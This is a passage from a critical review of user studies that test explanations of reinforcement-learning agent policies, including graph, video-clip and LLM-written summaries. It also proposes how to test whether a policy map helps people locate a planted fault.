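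*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measures understanding and preference separately, which lets researchers check whether people prefer the explanations that improve their predictions. Its 29 participants predict an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them, and separately choose which of two explanations is more helpful. Because everyone makes the unaided predictions first, practice could account for some of the improvement with explanations.

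### Telling agents apart

Luss and colleagues tested SSX, which groups states by the agent's likely paths, on two agents in a small version of Pac-Man. One agent was rewarded for eating food and the other for hunting the ghost. After removing five apparent duplicates, they had answers from 32 people with technical backgrounds. Each person saw ten SSX explanations and ten based on a decision tree, and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear" for each.

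People identified the agents significantly more accurately with SSX (p = 0.01). They chose "Unclear" for under 5% of SSX's explanations and over 25% of the other explanations. If the researchers counted "Unclear" as a wrong answer, part of SSX's lead came from people declining to guess when shown the other explanations. There were also only two possible goals, and an example of Pac-Man chasing the ghost makes the answer nearly obvious.

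In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a conference paper on a study they first published in 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) tested the choice of video clips separately from the addition of saliency maps. They trained three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 crowd workers short clips of each. One group saw randomly sampled moments of play, and the other saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids showing similar states. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips.

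People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent, and were more satisfied. When the clips had no saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing which of two agents should play for them. This choice is a better measure of trust than a rating, because the researchers knew which agent scored higher and could check whether people chose it.

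Saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results, although there was a weak trend towards better descriptions of the agents' strategies. Most people didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. The negative result is fairly credible because Huber and colleagues developed the saliency method themselves. Their main finding for policy-level explanations is that the choice of states affects what people learn, even when the clips are otherwise the same.

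The xSRL study comes closest to testing risk maps. Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people and gave each one of three explanations: estimates of reward and risk for single states, a plain CAPS graph, or an xSRL graph that combines the two. The agent had to steer around obstacles while under attack, first without protection and then with one of three safety methods. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents.

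| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48.14% | 68.88% | 70% |
| Plain graph | 60.37% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Graph with reward and risk | 60.37% | 77.4% | 81% |

The last column averages the results for the three safety methods. Shefin and colleagues say the study confirmed their hypothesis that the combined graph would do better than either part alone. But on the unsafe agents, where people most need to recognise danger, adding the risk values made no difference. On the safe agents, the combined graph beat the plain graph by 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error with 270 answers per method. When people had to choose the safer agent, the plain graph did slightly better.

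The tables are also inconsistent. For the plain graph, the paper reports accuracies of 80%, 40.2% and 73.3% with the three safety methods. These average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. The 40.2% is probably the mistake. Thirty people answered three questions each, so every percentage should correspond to a whole number of answers out of 90, and 40.2% is the only one of the nine in that table that doesn't. Replacing it with 67.8%, or 61 correct answers, would give the reported average. Accuracy with the combined graph was 78.9% for the same agent, so this correction would shrink the combined graph's lead from 39 percentage points to 11.

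The scores may also be weak evidence that the graphs helped. For the agent with the 78.9% score, the xSRL graph predicted only 31.7% of the actions correctly in the fidelity test. Either people got many of their answers from something other than the graph, or the questions covered states where the graph was unusually accurate. Everyone had watched videos of the agent failing without protection and succeeding with it. No group saw the videos without an explanation, so there is no way to tell how much the graphs added.

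### Written summaries

Many readers would prefer a few paragraphs to a graph. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which uses a language model to write a summary of an agent's policy. A simple program first turns each observation and action into words, such as "The agent is facing a locked door". The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then uses these descriptions and the rewards to write several candidate summaries. If there is too much text, it summarises parts first and then combines the results.

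To choose among the candidate summaries, SySLLM converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages these lists and picks the candidate at the median distance from the average. This tends to exclude odd summaries, but all the candidates come from the same model, so it doesn't filter out mistakes that most of them share.

Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM on 192 people, using three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent had a wide view of its surroundings, one had a narrow view, and one acted at random. People rated SySLLM's text summaries higher than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos on all eight scales, and 75.5% preferred the text. They then matched a summary to one of three short videos of agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. However, with roughly 96 people in each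 group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

For the narrow-view agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers, though again not significantly more accurate. One participant noticed that the agent in the video seemed to turn at random and wrote, "The summary explains why." But SySLLM's language model works from the agent's observations, actions and rewards, without access to its network, so any reason it gives for the agent's behavior is a guess.

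A summary can also leave out an agent's faults. The narrow-view agent opened the door in 77% of episodes and took 44 steps on average, compared with 93% and 20 steps for the wide-view agent. The published points from the narrow-view agent's summary include two useful clues, a habit of following the right-hand wall and a dependence on nearby objects, but they also describe the agent as finding keys and doors efficiently and using them correctly. A developer who read only these points wouldn't learn that the agent fails in almost a quarter of episodes.

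To check for invented content, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. The paper describes both measures as "consistently above 0.8", but five of the 16 averages for individual agents are below 0.8, the lowest being 0.687. All the experts rejected one statement, that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles. Such errors are hard for a reader to catch because they sound plausible.

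The paper also compares the summaries with performance figures, but this is a weak check. For example, it cites an agent's 93% success rate as support for the claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door. An agent that always went to the farthest key could succeed just as often. Counting how often the agent turns towards the nearest object would be a better check.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test written explanations without human participants. They group the states in which the agent takes each action, describe the groups with phrases such as "speed is high", and convert the descriptions into rules. They then measure how many of the agent's recorded actions the rules predict and how well the rules perform when they choose actions in the agent's place. They also count the conditions in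 each explanation and how many of them appear under more than one action.

Terra and colleagues tried three language models for turning the data into text, but the models dropped some of the information and presented other parts badly. They therefore use fixed sentence templates for the text and a language model only to interpret the user's question. The results are accurate but tiring to read. One answer about when an agent will tilt a phone antenna upwards starts with a condition on five measurements, which applies in 19% of cases, followed by "OR" and another condition.

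Their Cart Pole results also show why predicting most of the agent's actions isn't enough. The rules matched almost three-quarters of the actions but earned only 15% to 20% of the highest score, on average. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states. A person who predicted the agent equally well could also be wrong in those states.

### Finding a fault

None of these experiments asked people to find a region where an agent acts badly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) comes closer, testing in a randomised trial with 70 people whether explanations help users identify what caused an agent's failure in a crafting game. This skill is valuable for debugging, but the participants already know that something went wrong, whereas a developer with a policy map first has to find the failure. The paper also predicts that explanations will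 increase people's trust in the agent, which is odd because the explanations concern its failures.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) studies a task better suited to operators, in which a person watches an agent and can take over for a fixed number of steps when they expect it to act suboptimally. Researchers can then measure the reward the person and agent earn together. In the robot example, someone who understood the summary would take over at the junction, while someone who had learned only that the skid is dangerous would take over too late.

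A direct test could use the planted defects described earlier. The researcher damages an agent in one region, shows people videos of the agent and a map of ten regions, and asks which region contains the fault. A guess would be right 10% of the time, so if 30 people guessed, seven or more of them would be right less than 3% of the time. A second group should see the same videos without the map, since the videos alone may be enough to find the fault. Some people should also see an undamaged agent, because otherwise a map that makes every agent look faulty would appear to work.

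The participants should include the people who would use the map. Crowd workers and students are reasonable stand-ins for an operator with no knowledge of reinforcement learning, but their results can't show whether a map helps a developer, who already has logs, reward curves and a simulator. The small games in these studies are also a problem, because anyone can understand a five-state robot from its floor plan, and a map is most useful when the state space is too large to inspect.

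Independent tests would help too. In each study whose results are described here, at least one of the researchers had helped to develop the method being tested. Researchers usually choose the task, the questions and the rival explanation, and each choice can help their own method, as with the unlabelled graph in the CAPS study. This doesn't always favour the new method, as the saliency maps showed, and Ofra Amir helped to create both SySLLM and the videos it was compared with.

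### What to put on the map

In the CAPS study, the main difficulty was recognising the region. About 22% of people picked the wrong region, and 89% of those who picked the right one also predicted the action correctly. Labels should therefore describe what a reader can see, such as "on the bridge", not internal quantities such as "value 5". A label for a fault should also give the consequence and the alternative: "The agent turns right at the junction, and one run in five ends in a fall. Turning left avoids this and earns 3 more on average."

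None of the studies here establishes the best number of regions. More detail usually makes a description more accurate, but the gain can be small. When Terra and colleagues increased the number of levels for each measurement from two to six, accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, while the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 21. A sensible compromise is to show the few regions with the largest losses first and let readers open the others.

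Readers also need examples. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets users ask for clips of particular behaviour instead of giving everyone the same summary. Someone with doubts about the bridge could ask for clips of the agent crossing it. These should include both skids and safe crossings, with a note of how common each is, because a single clip would show a safe crossing four times out of five. Interactive clips work best with a map, because a reader who doesn't know about the skids won't ask to see them.

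The CAPS and xSRL graphs give risks as single numbers, so a reader can't tell a risk based on thousands of visits from one based on five. An analyst can print the counts, such as "200 skids in 1,000 crossings", and add how often the region reappeared when she rebuilt the map with other settings. She should keep this uncertainty about the map separate from the agent's own uncertainty, since the two call for different responses. Places that the rollouts never reached also need a distinct mark, because a reader may take the robot's corridor for a wall if it is left blank.
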